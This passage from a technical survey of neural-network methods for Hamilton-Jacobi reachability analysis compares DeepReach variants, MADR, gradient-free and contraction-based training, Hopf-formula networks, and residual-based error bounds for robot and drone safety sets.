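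Fine-tuning adds a penalty wherever the network classifies a state as safe but the rollout from it failed. Since a rollout can fail from a safe state, the penalty also lowers some correct values. This shrinks the safe set, which is usually acceptable if fewer unsafe states are classified as safe. But the penalty depends on good labels and a reasonable initial network. When Teoh and colleagues tried fine-tuning on their comparison methods, it encouraged overfitting and made the results worse.

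Feng and colleagues tested the method on four systems without an adversary: a drone that moves vertically (two state variables), a one-tenth-scale race car (seven), a quadrotor (13) and a publisher-subscriber system (40). They judged the learned functions partly by how much safe volume remained after a sampling-based correction. The method produced more accurate reachable sets and stronger safety assurances than existing methods. In August 2026 Park and Tu still described it as a state-of-the-art solver. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) groups it with other improvements to DeepReach, including the exact terminal condition and labels from quickly solved linear problems.

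### Adding an adversary

With a disturbance, the smallest margin along a rollout is no longer a lower bound on V. A poor control still makes this margin too low, but a disturbance short of the worst case makes it too high, and one can't tell from the label which error is larger.

Suppose a sideways wind of up to 0.5 blows in the pillar example, so that y' = u + d with |d| ≤ 0.5. The worst wind always pushes the robot back towards the centreline and halves its sideways speed. From (2.5, 0), the robot's closest approach is at a sideways distance of 0.83, so V = −0.17 and the state is lost. If the simulated wind blows outwards instead, the robot moves sideways at 1.5 and passes the pillar with a margin of 0.5, so the rollout would label the lost state as safe.

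Searching over both players at once is hard, because every candidate control needs its own worst disturbance. Teoh and colleagues search for one player at a time and let the current network play the other. They build two sets of labels:

- For the control set, the program samples control sequences and keeps the best. At each step the disturbance is the one that most decreases Vθ, according to the network's slopes.
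- For the disturbance set, the program samples disturbance sequences and keeps the most harmful. The control follows the network's induced policy.

If both searches were perfect and ran over the full horizon, the true value V would lie between the two labels. The control label, which comes from the best reply to one particular disturbance policy, would be at least V because that policy may not be the worst. Likewise, the disturbance label, which is the worst outcome for one particular control policy, would be at most V. As the network improves, the two policies approach the optimal ones and the gap between the labels narrows. In practice the searches are imperfect, so neither label is a reliable bound. The control label can fall below V when the search misses the best reply, and the disturbance label can exceed V when the search misses the worst disturbance.

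The loss sums the distances from Vθ to the labels in both sets. If a state had one label from each set, every value between the two labels would give the same total distance, and the residual would determine which of these values the network learns.

The method differs from its predecessor in two further ways. It skips supervised pretraining and collects its first labels only after a period of ordinary curriculum training, because an untrained network has no sensible slopes for the adversary to follow. It also computes the adversary's slopes at the time-to-go the curriculum has reached, to avoid querying the network at times on which it has not yet trained.

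Teoh and colleagues do not prove convergence or bound the error, and they leave formal guarantees to future work. *ConDR*, which later measured MADR's false safe labels, points out that MADR's loss still penalises positive and negative residuals equally.

### How well MADR performs

Most of the experiments compare MADR with DeepReach and with ISAACS, a reinforcement-learning method that trains separate controller and adversary networks against each other. In each problem, all methods trained for the same number of iterations. MADR took longer per iteration, so its total training time was 3.6 to 5.4 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 hours for DeepReach.

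The clearest test is a pursuit game between two vehicles, because a grid solver can compute a solution to compare against. Each vehicle has a position and a heading, moves at 0.5 metres per second and turns at up to 1.9 radians per second. The pursuer wins if it comes within 0.36 metres of the evader during a three-second horizon. Teoh and colleagues also tested the learned policies in games starting from 100 states that are just inside the safe set according to the grid solution. The last column gives the share of these games in which each method's evader lost to the grid solver's pursuer.

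| Method | States labelled unsafe | Overlap with grid solution | Evader caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid solver | 7.51% | 1.000 | 10% |
| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 | 17% |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 | 71% |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 0.928 | 60% |

The overlap, the volume two sets share divided by the volume they cover together, makes the weaker methods look better than they are. The overlap figures are consistent with the volumes only if they compare the safe sets, which take up more than nine tenths of the region, so a function that labelled every state safe would score about 0.92. The unsafe volumes show the errors more clearly. DeepReach must have missed at least 39% of the unsafe states and ISAACS at least 95%, while MADR's unsafe set is slightly larger than the true one, and it can have labelled almost no unsafe states as safe. Even the grid solver's evader lost 10% of its games, which shows that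 small policy errors this close to the boundary can lose a game.

In a second problem, a quadrotor modeled with 13 state variables had to avoid a pillar while wind pushed and twisted it. Across 100,000 simulated trajectories, the safe rate was 98.9% for MADR and 86.6% for ISAACS. MADR also rarely predicted a larger safety margin than the quadrotor achieved.

A game between two drones has 20 state variables and no reference solution, so the methods can only be compared by playing them against each other. The evader has to stay out of a region below the pursuer, where the downwash would hit it. Over a one-second horizon, MADR's evader lost 0% to 7% of its games, depending on the pursuer. DeepReach's evader lost 8% to 11%, and one controlled by online MPC lost 21% to 29%. The pursuers differed much less. Against DeepReach's evader, each won 8% to 11% of its games, and with 100 games per pairing,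 differences that small are within chance.

The pursuit policy was weaker in longer games because its value function, trained over a horizon of a few seconds, gives little guidance to a pursuer too far away to make a catch in that time. Teoh and colleagues therefore trained a second function that rewards the pursuer for keeping its maximum distance from the evader small over the horizon. The pursuer follows this function when the slopes of the first are too small to guide it, and returns to the first when a catch becomes possible.

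The combination was tested on two small wheeled robots in games lasting up to 500 seconds, from six starting positions. The combined pursuer caught the grid solver's evader in 37 seconds on average, compared with 31 for the grid solver's own pursuer, 84 for MADR without the second function, and 355 for DeepReach. MADR did less well as an evader, lasting 15 seconds against the grid solver's pursuer, compared with 11 for DeepReach and 31 for the grid solver.

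With two real quadrotors, the second function raised the time the pursuer spent in a capture position from 11.6% to 26.4% of a three-minute flight. In the last trials, a quadrotor played against a humanoid robot that a person steered by remote control. When evading, the quadrotor tended to fly low and sidestep the humanoid, which still occasionally hit it with a knee.

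## Training without spatial gradients and networks built on solution formulas

MPC-guided DeepReach and MADR add trajectory labels, but they still train on the residual, so they need accurate slopes of Vθ in every state variable. Some newer methods train instead on the short-time recursion behind the differential equation. Others use formulas that solve the equation exactly for simple systems.

### The recursion as a training target

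For a time step h, the recursion from which the equation was derived is

V(x,τ) = min{ l(x), max over u and min over d of V(x⁺, τ − h) },

where x⁺ is the state one step later. Once the values at τ − h are known, the right-hand side is just a number, and the network at τ can learn it by ordinary regression.

In the pillar example with R = 1 and h = 0.1, the state (2.5, 0.5) has V = 0.5. Suppose the network is already correct at τ − h but returns 0.6 at τ. Steering outwards leads to (2.4, 0.6), where the value is 0.5, and steering inwards leads to (2.4, 0.4), where it is 0.4. The present margin is 1.5, so the target is min{1.5, 0.5} = 0.5, and training lowers the network's output from 0.6 towards 0.5. The residual could not make this correction, because at this state it depends only on the slopes.

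The loss no longer contains spatial gradients, so ordinary ReLU networks can be used. The next state can also come from a simulator without explicit equations. But the recursion has a time-step error, since it holds the control fixed during each step and can miss a closest approach between steps. It also has a bootstrapping error because the targets, like refreshed rollout labels, contain the network's own output, so its errors carry over to longer horizons.

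Reinforcement-learning methods usually stabilise this recursion by discounting future values. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) points out that late failures then count for less, and the computed safe set can be too large or too small.

### Probing instead of differentiating

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* applies the recursion without a discount. It assumes the control and the disturbance enter the dynamics linearly, so in continuous time the best choice for each input lies at one end of its range. To find which end, the training program simulates one step with the input at its maximum and another with the input at its minimum, then compares the network's values at the two resulting states. A system with 79 inputs needs 158 such evaluations,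 whereas trying every combination of extremes would take 2⁷⁹.

The actions found this way are the teacher. A second network, the student, learns to imitate them, which avoids training a controller and an adversary against each other. The value network then learns from an even mixture of two targets:

- The teacher target applies the recursion once, using the teacher's actions.
- The student target follows the student's actions for several steps and takes the smallest margin on the way or the network's value at the end, whichever is lower.

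The teacher targets keep the values close to optimal play even when the student performs poorly, and the student targets keep them consistent with what the learned policy achieves over longer stretches.

To limit bootstrapping error, the method divides the horizon into windows and gives each its own networks. The method starts training with the window at τ = 0. At the end of each window, it fine-tunes the value network on rollouts, with extra weight on false safe labels, and then freezes it as the starting point for the next window.

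On the narrow-passage problem with an eight-second horizon, the method's policy brought both cars safely to their goals in 99.7% of rollouts from ordinary traffic positions, compared with 2.5% for MPC-guided DeepReach and 3.5% for a reinforcement-learning method. Replacing the windows with a single network for the whole horizon reduced success the most, to 9%, while removing fine-tuning reduced it to 66%.

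In another test, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate. The method's success rate was only 4.8%, because most random starting states lead to failure whatever the controller does. The rate was 0.6% for MPC-guided DeepReach and 2.1% for a tuned predictive controller. A sampling check could certify almost all of the method's learned safe set at a violation rate of at most 1%, but it could certify none of the safe set from either learned baseline.

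The advantage nearly disappears on the publisher-subscriber system, in which one uncontrolled variable influences many separately controlled ones. With 40 variables the mean squared error was 0.006, compared with 0.007 for MPC-guided DeepReach, and with 80 variables it was 0.023, compared with 0.026. The method therefore seems to help more with long horizons and sharp-cornered boundaries than with large numbers of variables.

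On the narrow passage, success was between 93% and 100% for time steps of 0.05 to 0.15 seconds, but 79% at 0.3 seconds and 82% at 0.025. Long steps distort the dynamics, while short steps require more updates, each of which adds error, and make the probed values harder to tell apart. In the pillar example above, the two probed values differ by exactly h, so with h = 0.01 a network error of about 0.01 can reverse the choice of direction.

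Restricting the control to its extremes also introduces an error in discrete time. A robot on a ridge 0.1 metres wide that moves 0.2 metres sideways in each step at full speed will fall off whichever way it steers, but would stay safe if it didn't steer. Without a disturbance, the restriction can only lower the computed value, so the error is cautious. This error vanishes as the time step shrinks, because rapid switching between extremes can imitate any intermediate control. The proof covers the exact recursion for a single player, but the network's own errors can still raise or lower the value.

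### A recursion that contracts

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, approximate the equation ∂V/∂τ = H with two different step sizes. They estimate the slope in time over a step a, and the change along the motion over a step b. Solving for the current value gives

V(x,τ) = min{ l(x), (1 − β)·V(x, τ − a) + β·max over u of V(x + b·f(x,u), τ) }, with β = a/(a + b).

The unknown values at τ appear on both sides, so the solver starts from a guess and applies the formula repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest possible error by β. The experiments used a = 0.02 and b = 0.005 seconds, which gives β = 0.8. If the initial guess is wrong by at most 0.2, the error is at most 0.16 after one application and about 0.02 after ten. An update with this property is called a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. Discounting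 also produces a contraction, but it changes the problem being solved.

The one-step finite-horizon recursion uses only values already computed at τ − h, so it has a unique solution without contraction. Contract2Reach needs contraction because it puts 80% of the weight on values it is still computing.

Lee and colleagues proved that the exact solution of their scheme converges to the viscosity solution as both steps shrink to zero. The theorem assumes that there is no disturbance and that the dynamics and margins are bounded and Lipschitz (their rates of change with the state are limited). For the network's errors, they rely on a general bound from dynamic programming, which is loose at β = 0.8. Even if every regression is accurate to within 0.01 at every state and the choice of control is perfect, the bound allows an error of 0.4 in the resulting policy's value within a single time slice.

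The program trains a separate network for each time slice and freezes it before moving to the next. For the two larger test problems, the program also rolls out the learned policy to a slice it has already finished, and trains on whichever estimate is lower, the rollout's or the contraction's. The rollouts still use the network's slopes to choose controls, but the training loss does not differentiate through them.

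The table shows results at each method's best learning rate. A state has a false safe label if the network labels it safe but the policy induced by the network fails to keep the system safe from that state. In the publisher-subscriber problem, "safe" means able to reach a target. The last column gives the share of 100 two-dimensional slices on which the learned boundary had the wrong number of curves.

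| Method | Drone, false safe | Quadrotor (13), false safe | Publisher-subscriber (40), false safe | Publisher-subscriber, wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.4% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 58% |
| MPC-guided DeepReach | 1.4% | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Park and Tu | 2.6% | 0.20% | 2.5% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.0% | 27% |

Contract2Reach did best on the vertical drone, but on the 40-variable system it had twelve times as many false safe labels as MPC-guided DeepReach. It drew better boundaries on that system, although averaging over the learning rates tested narrows the gap to 37% against 52%. The two measures disagree because the slices with badly drawn boundaries occupy a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so random test states almost never land on them.

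### The Hopf formula

For some systems, a formula gives the value at a single state without a grid or a trained network. The best known, the Hopf formula, requires the margin to be convex (bowl-shaped) and the Hamiltonian to depend only on the slopes p.

A convex function equals the highest of its tangent planes at every point. The pillar's margin, max(|x|,|y|) − 1, is the highest of the four planes x − 1, −x − 1, y − 1 and −y − 1. Since a plane has the same slope everywhere, the equation ∂S/∂τ = H raises or lowers the whole plane at the constant rate H(p). The Hopf formula moves every plane in this way and then takes the highest:

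S(x,τ) = max over p of { p·x − l*(p) + τ·H(p) }, where l*(p) = max over x of { p·x − l(x) }.

The term l*(p) sets the starting height of the plane with slope p. The result, S, is the best margin the system can have after exactly τ seconds.

In the pillar example H = −pₓ + |p_y|, so the plane x − 1 sinks at unit speed and the other three rise at the same speed. After 1.25 seconds at (2.5, 0), the sinking plane has fallen from 1.5 to 0.25, and the two planes for y have risen from −1 to 0.25. The highest value is 0.25, which matches the closest approach found earlier.

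S depends only on the final moment. Taking the smallest S over all times up to the horizon accounts for the whole trajectory. For the pillar, this minimum equals V exactly, because the same steering is best for every moment. In other avoidance problems the minimum can be too high, since a different control may be best for each moment and the system can follow only one.

Each evaluation of the formula is a search over n slopes and does not depend on neighbouring states. *Algorithms of Data Development For Deep Learning and Feedback Design* (2019) calls this property "causality-free". It makes the formula well suited to producing training labels one at a time. The formula also extends to linear dynamics, x' = Ax + Bu. *A Primal-Dual Method for Optimal Control and Trajectory Generation in High-Dimensional Systems* (2017) removes the term Ax by a change of variables, which leaves a Hamiltonian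 that depends only on the slopes and time.

The construction fails outside these conditions. With two pillars, the margin is the smaller of two convex functions, so it is no longer convex. The planes that fit underneath it describe one large obstacle that also fills the gap between the pillars. With a car, the direction of motion depends on the heading, so H depends on the state and the planes bend over time.

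### Linear solutions as labels

*Linear Supervision for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional Neural Control and Differential Games* (Sharpless, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the Hopf formula to a linear approximation of the nonlinear dynamics. The formula quickly provides values for the linear system, and the network trains on these values together with the residual of the true equation. Training then starts from a rough solution and refines it.

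They proposed two ways of combining the two signals and tested them on a 50-variable game and a ten-variable quadrotor. Each method improved either speed or accuracy. The formula requires a convex target set but allows for an opponent.

These labels have a different weakness from those of predictive control. A linear label is the correct value for a linear approximation of the system, so even without a disturbance it can be too high or too low where the approximation is poor. Sharpless and colleagues note that few earlier methods using the formula on nonlinear systems offered guarantees, and those that did were typically too conservative. The residual has to correct the linear solution's errors, so the linear solution helps less when the system is strongly nonlinear.

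### Networks that solve the equation exactly

Darbon, Langlois and Meng (2019), in *Overcoming the curse of dimensionality for some Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equations*, turned the moving planes into a network. Each unit computes the height of one plane, and the output is the highest:

S(x,τ) = max over i of { pᵢ·x − τ·θᵢ − γᵢ }.

Here θᵢ is the rate at which plane i sinks and γᵢ sets its starting height. They proved that such a network is exactly the viscosity solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation whose starting function and Hamiltonian follow from the weights. For the pillar, four units represent S exactly, including its kinks.

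The network requires the conditions of the Hopf formula and a starting function made of flat pieces. The number of pieces can be small, and one example with 16 variables needs 37 units. But for some starting functions the network still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. If the starting function is the sum of the absolute values of the n variables, the network needs 2ⁿ units, which is 65,536 for 16 variables and about 10¹⁵ for 50.

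A network that can represent the solution exactly still needs the right weights, and training may fail to find them. Darbon and colleagues tried to recover the weights from sampled values of the solution with Adam, a standard training algorithm. For networks of only two units in 32 dimensions, the average relative error in the slopes was about 10⁻⁹ in one test case and about 0.4 in two others.

Darbon and Meng (2020), in *On some neural network architectures that can represent viscosity solutions*, dropped the requirement of a convex starting function and required a convex Hamiltonian instead. One of their networks outputs the minimum of several copies of a convex function, each centred on a different point. It can represent the distance to the nearest of several targets, which a maximum of planes cannot. They proved that this network's output is a viscosity solution, but did not prove that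 it is the only one, because the Hamiltonian is infinite for some slopes.

Both papers solve the equation without the term V − l, so their networks give the value at a final time and do not account for earlier collisions. When the task is to reach a target and there is no opponent, taking the minimum over arrival times corrects this exactly. For avoidance, the same step can label unsafe states as safe.

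## When a small equation error implies a correct value function

Except in special cases with an exact formula, training reduces the residual but never removes it. A guarantee for a trained network therefore requires a bound on how far Vθ can be from V when the residual is small. This bound depends on whether the residual is small on average or at every point, and on whether V has kinks.

### Zero residual almost everywhere

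In the simplest example, a robot moves along a line at unit speed between two exits at x = −1 and x = 1, and V(x) is the time it needs to reach the nearer one. V satisfies |V'| = 1 with V = 0 at both ends, and the viscosity solution is 1 − |x|. But a sawtooth with slopes of +1 and −1 also satisfies the equation except at its corners. A sawtooth with 100 teeth never rises above 0.01, although a robot in the middle needs one second to get out.

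The averaged squared residual is the same for all these functions, because their corners are isolated points and add nothing to an average. *Finite-difference least square methods for solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations using neural networks* (Esteve-Yagüe, Tsai and Massucco, 2024) shows four such solutions on an interval, all of which minimise the usual physics-informed loss. A sine network can only round these corners, but its loss approaches zero as the rounded stretches get shorter.

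Training can also get stuck at a function that doesn't satisfy the equation at any point. For the equivalent equation (V')² = 1, the constant function V = 0 has a residual of −1 everywhere. But a small change to this function has no first-order effect on (V')², so the gradient of the loss is zero and gradient descent stays at V = 0.

In a reachability problem, the network also has to match the margin at τ = 0 and stay at or below it afterwards. These conditions do not restore uniqueness. Keep the robot from the pillar example, but replace the pillar with an endless wall at x = 0. The margin is l = x, steering is useless, and V = x − τ. Now consider

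W(x,y,τ) = x − min(τ, |y|).

W equals the margin at τ = 0 and never exceeds it. Where |y| is larger than τ, W is the true value. Where |y| is smaller, W = x − |y|, which does not change with τ, and H = −1 + 1 = 0, so the equation holds there too. W therefore satisfies the equation almost everywhere, with zero residual except on the creases. But from (1, 0) with two seconds left, the robot hits the wall after one second. The true value there is −1, while W gives +1 and falsely labels the state safe.

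If a network rounds the crease at y = 0 over a strip 0.001 wide, in a region six units wide, about 11 of DeepReach's 65,000 training points fall in the strip, and the average residual stays below 0.0002. Labels from rollouts would reveal the error immediately, because every rollout from (1, 0) hits the wall.

### From residual to value

A bound on the residual at every point is much stronger than a bound on its average. Suppose that Vθ is differentiable, equals l at τ = 0, never exceeds l, and satisfies

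∂Vθ/∂τ − H(x,∇Vθ) ≤ ρ

at every state and time-to-go. Then Vθ ≤ V + ρτ.

To see why, start at a state x with τ seconds left and let the system follow the policy induced by Vθ. After s seconds the state is x(s) and the time-to-go is τ − s. Let φ(s) = Vθ(x(s), τ − s) be the network's value along the way. By the chain rule,

φ'(s) = ∇Vθ·f − ∂Vθ/∂τ.

Under the induced policy, ∇Vθ·f is at least H whatever the disturbance does. Hence φ'(s) ≥ H − ∂Vθ/∂τ ≥ −ρ, and the network's value falls by at most ρ per second. The margin is never below the network's value, so

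l(x(s)) ≥ φ(s) ≥ Vθ(x,τ) − ρs ≥ Vθ(x,τ) − ρτ

for the whole horizon. The system can therefore keep its smallest margin at or above Vθ − ρτ against any disturbance, which means that V ≥ Vθ − ρτ. A full proof also has to deal with controls that jump as the policy switches. The trajectory must stay in the region where the bound on the residual holds, because outside it the network's value can fall at any rate.

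The argument also shows that the induced policy itself keeps the system safe when it starts in any state where Vθ > ρτ. An engineer can therefore obtain a sound safe set by raising the threshold from zero to the level shift δ = ρT, where T is the full horizon.

For the reverse bound, suppose also that ∂Vθ/∂τ − H ≥ −ρ wherever Vθ is below l. This time the disturbance answers each control with the choice that most reduces Vθ. The network's value then rises by at most ρ per second until it meets the margin or time runs out. At that moment the margin equals the network's value, so the system has met a margin of at most Vθ + ρτ. Together the two bounds give

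|Vθ − V| ≤ ρτ.

If we know only that the full residual, max{∂Vθ/∂τ − H, Vθ − l}, lies between −ρ and ρ, then Vθ may exceed l by as much as ρ, and the bound on the error in Vθ becomes ρ(1 + τ). An error in the terminal condition increases this bound by at most the size of that error.

Only the first of the two bounds protects against false safe labels, and it needs only an upper limit on the residual. A large negative residual makes the safe set smaller than necessary. This is why it matters that, as *ConDR* remarks, MADR's loss penalises positive and negative residuals equally.

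The wall example shows that the bound cannot be improved in general. When a network rounds the crease of W, the sideways slope at y = 0 is zero, so H = −1 and the residual there is 1. With ρ = 1 and two seconds left, Vθ can be at most 2 too high at (1, 0) under the bound, which is exactly the difference between +1 and −1.

### Hofgard's theorem

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* proves a limit version of this result for DeepReach. Hofgard replaces the averages in the loss with the largest terminal error and the largest residual. If this worst-case loss goes to zero over a sequence of networks, regardless of how training lowers it, the networks converge uniformly to V, meaning their largest error over any bounded region goes to zero.

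The proof treats each network as the exact solution of a slightly altered equation, with the network's residual on the right-hand side. As the residuals vanish, the upper and lower limits of the networks satisfy the two inequalities that define a viscosity solution. A comparison principle then implies that the two limits are equal. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, which Hofgard leaves to future work, but the comparison argument above gives one for differentiable networks.

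The theorem assumes that V is a classical solution, meaning that it has a gradient everywhere and satisfies the equation in the ordinary sense. It also assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate. Many safety problems have no such solution, because V has kinks like the one in the pillar example. Margins that take the minimum of several requirements add more kinks.

Hofgard acknowledges that the proof does not cover reachability equations that have only viscosity solutions, but considers it harmless to assume a differentiable solution for Air3D. This is doubtful because the BRT in Air3D has sharp edges, whereas a differentiable value function with a nonzero gradient at the boundary would make the BRT's surface smooth. The standard DeepReach network was also noticeably worse in the experiments when the two vehicles faced each other and the evader had to choose a side.

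Some papers state the link between loss and solution without these conditions. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) write in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* that a network whose loss converges to zero is the unique viscosity solution, although their certificates depend on a residual bound over the whole domain. A smooth network with zero residual at every point is the viscosity solution, but an average loss can approach zero while the network stays far from V. This happens in the wall example, even though V is smooth there.

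### What a kink does to the worst-case bound

The comparison argument assumes that Vθ is smooth, but not that V is. Kinks in V are still a problem because they keep ρ large, however accurate the network is.

Take the pillar with R = 1 and a smooth network that is within 0.01 of V everywhere. In front of the pillar, V = (x + |y|)/2 − 1 when enough time is left. For a fixed x and τ, V is lowest on the centreline and rises at a rate of 1/2 on both sides. The network's output must therefore also have a minimum close to the centreline, and at that minimum its sideways slope is zero. This leaves H = −∂Vθ/∂x, so the first term of the residual is

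∂Vθ/∂τ + ∂Vθ/∂x,

which is the rate at which the minimum rises when x and τ increase together. Between x = 1, τ = 1 and x = 2, τ = 2, the minimum of the true V rises from −0.5 to 0. The network's minimum must rise by at least 0.48 over the same stretch, so somewhere on the way the residual is at least 0.48.

Making the network more accurate does not tighten the bound. A network within 0.001 of V still has a residual of at least 0.498 somewhere. With two seconds left, the bound ρτ is about 1, although the actual error is at most 0.001. If an engineer used this bound as a level shift, the safe set on the centreline would begin near x = 4 instead of x = 2.

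A smooth function can avoid positive residuals, which makes it sound, but it must then be pessimistic near the kink. Its minimum over sideways position cannot rise as x and τ increase together. If the function is accurate one unit to either side of the centreline, it must drop to −0.5, the margin of a robot that never steers, somewhere on the line x = 2.5 with two seconds left. The true value there is at least 0.25. The dip can be very narrow, because steep sides only increase H, so the safe set need not lose much volume.

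Kinks also make the worst-case residual a poor guide for training. In the two-exit problem, any smooth function that is zero at both ends has zero slope somewhere in between, so its largest residual is at least 1. The constant function V = 0 has a largest residual of exactly 1, so by this measure no such smooth approximation of 1 − |x| is better than the constant.

### Training on the worst points

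The worst-case loss has clear advantages for problems with smooth solutions. *Is $L^2$ Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies control problems in which random noise disturbs the motion. The noise adds second derivatives to the equation, and these smooth out kinks in the solution.

They considered losses that average the p-th power of the residual, where p = 2 is the usual choice and larger powers give more weight to the points with the largest residuals. For n state variables and any p up to n/4, they constructed a problem in which a function with the correct terminal values can have an arbitrarily small loss and still be arbitrarily far from the solution. The squared loss is in this range when n is at least eight. For a class of running costs, they also proved that a small loss implies small errors in the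 value and its slopes if p is large enough. The required p grows in proportion to n.

This suggests using the largest residual directly. Before each weight update, their program moves every training point 20 small steps in the direction that increases the squared residual, then trains on the new points. They tested this on a problem with a known solution.

| Relative error | Average squared loss | Training on worst points |
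|---|---|---|
| Value, 100 variables | 3.5% | 0.27% |
| Value and slopes, 100 variables | 11.3% | 2.2% |
| Value, 250 variables | 6.7% | 0.95% |
| Value and slopes, 250 variables | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The squared loss did not fail as badly as the theorem allows, but its errors were 4 to 13 times as large. Raising the power p alone did not work. With 100 variables, the error in the value was 2.4% for p = 4, 54% for p = 8 and 113% for p = 16. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of minimising such losses, since the theorem applies only if training makes the loss small.

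The reachability equation has no noise term, so these theorems do not apply to it. Where V is smooth, the comparison argument applies instead. Where V has a kink, the search for points with large residuals would keep returning to it, because the residual there cannot become small. Even so, when Hofgard fine-tuned Air3D networks on the largest residual, they improved noticeably after only 1,000 iterations, or about five minutes. Over 10,000 iterations, training became less stable, but the largest error kept falling.

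### Adding viscosity

Another remedy is to smooth the equation slightly, as noise would. The vanishing viscosity method adds ε times the sum of the second derivatives of V to the right-hand side of ∂V/∂τ = H, solves the smoother problem, and lets ε shrink to zero. Under standard conditions, the solutions converge to the viscosity solution, which is named after this method.

In the two-exit problem, the modified equation is (V')² = 1 + εV''. Its solution has slope −tanh(x/ε), which is close to +1 on the left and −1 on the right and changes smoothly over a distance of a few ε. The peak is about 0.69ε too low, so with ε = 0.1 the value in the middle is 0.93 instead of 1. A negative ε would select the upside-down solution, |x| − 1.

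Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues show that for ε > 0, the correct solution is the only stationary point of this equation's averaged squared residual among smooth functions with the right end values. The sawtooth solutions and the incorrect stationary point at V = 0 disappear.

The method's second derivatives take extra time and memory to compute through a network. A ReLU network's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the added term has no effect on such a network. Even with other activations, a loss computed at sampled points can miss a sharp crease between two pieces that each satisfy the equation.

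### Losses built on monotone schemes

Grid solvers have long dealt with the same problem by estimating slopes from neighbouring values in a way that builds in some viscosity. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues train a network on the residual of such a scheme instead of the residual of the equation. For the two-exit problem, the Lax-Friedrichs scheme gives

[(V(x+δ) − V(x−δ))/2δ]² − 1 − α·[V(x+δ) + V(x−δ) − 2V(x)]/2δ,

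where δ is here the spacing between neighbouring points. The first bracket estimates the slope. The last term acts like viscosity of strength αδ/2, which vanishes as the spacing shrinks.

At a corner the estimated slope is zero, and the last term depends on which way the corner points. With α = 2, the residual is 1 at the peak of 1 − |x| and −3 at the bottom of a sawtooth valley, so the valley adds nine times as much to a squared loss. Part of this difference also appears at every training point within δ of the corner, so training no longer depends on sampling the corner itself. Computing the residual requires no automatic differentiation in the state variables, but it takes 2d + 1 network evaluations per training point in d dimensions.

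The scheme is monotone if raising V at the central point never lowers the output and raising V at a neighbour never increases it. Barles and Souganidis proved that the solutions of a monotone scheme converge to the viscosity solution as the spacing shrinks, provided the solutions stay bounded and the scheme approximates the right equation.

Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues proved that the scheme also removes false stopping points. If α exceeds the fastest rate at which H changes with the slopes, for slopes up to L, then any function with slope at most L at which the loss is stationary satisfies the scheme exactly. The condition on α does not depend on the spacing. The loss must be stationary with respect to the function's values, not a network's weights, so training a network can still get stuck. The theorem also requires H to be differentiable in the slopes, which rules out the pillar's |∂V/∂y|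 and most other reachability Hamiltonians.

Bokanowski, Esteve-Yagüe and Tsai (2026), in *Solving Hamilton-Jacobi equations by residual minimization of monotone finite-difference discretizations*, removed that restriction. Their theory covers Hamiltonians with absolute values, as long as the output of the scheme changes at a limited rate. For problems that evolve in time, they proved that the loss has exactly one stationary point and that

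largest error after n steps ≤ largest initial or boundary error + Δt · (sum of the largest residuals at steps 1 to n).

This is the same ρτ bound, except that it bounds the distance to the scheme's solution and requires no derivatives. A function with a kink can satisfy the scheme exactly, so the residual can go to zero, whereas it stayed near 1/2 in the pillar example. The remaining error is the difference between the scheme's solution and V, which shrinks with the spacing. The reachability equation fits this framework when written in the equivalent form ∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}. However, the theorem also assumes that the values at the edge of the region are known, which is rarely true in safety problems.

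The bound uses the largest residual, while training minimises the average squared residual. Bokanowski and colleagues also bound the average squared error by the average squared residual, but the constant in that bound is independent of the number of grid points only if the time step is small compared with the grid spacing.

Training can be slow even when the stationary point is unique. In a one-dimensional test with a spacing of 0.01, gradient descent on the grid values had not converged after 100,000 iterations. The remaining residual was concentrated around false kinks, about one grid cell wide, where the function curved the wrong way. Convergence was fast on coarse grids, so the method starts with a large spacing and reduces it in stages, starting each stage from the previous result. A network makes this easy because it already has a value at every point of the finer grid. The tests included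 problems with up to eight variables, one of them with an obstacle.

The 2024 experiments used a similar schedule and compared the results with exact solutions. The networks learned the distance to the boundary of a region, a higher-dimensional version of the two-exit problem. The table gives averages over ten runs with the longest training schedule for each region.

| Region | Variables | Largest true value | Mean squared error | Largest error |
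|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 3 | 0.000015 | 0.013 |
| Cube | 5 | 3 | 0.006 | 0.44 |
| Cube | 8 | 3 | 0.012 | 0.75 |
| Spherical shell | 5 | 2 | 0.012 | 0.40 |
| Spherical shell | 10 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.55 |

The networks were small, and training took from six seconds to about five and a half minutes on a desktop processor. They converged to the right solution rather than a sawtooth, but the largest errors in the higher-dimensional regions were between about a seventh and just over a quarter of the largest true value. The last training stages used α = 0.5, well below the value of 2 that the theorem requires for this equation, because less viscosity gives a sharper result. Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues also trained a network in two minutes for a pursuit game between two cars, which has four state variables. They evaluated it only by sample trajectories, so how often it labels unsafe states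 as safe is unknown.

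## Unsafe states labelled safe, and training that errs on the safe side

A learned value function can be accurate almost everywhere and still label some unsafe states safe, because a small error can change the sign of the value near the edge of the safe set. In the pillar example with R = 1, V is −0.05 at (1.9, 0), so the robot clips the pillar however it steers. An error of +0.1 would raise this value to +0.05 and label every state on the centreline between x = 1.8 and x = 2 as safe. An error of −0.1 would reject the safe states between x = 2 and x = 2.2, which restricts the robot but causes no crash.

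### How false safe labels arise

The standard loss penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although only positive ones push Vθ above V. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues found that DeepReach, trained with this loss, gave values that were too high at 34% of the states in Air3D and 53% in its six-variable version, Air6D.

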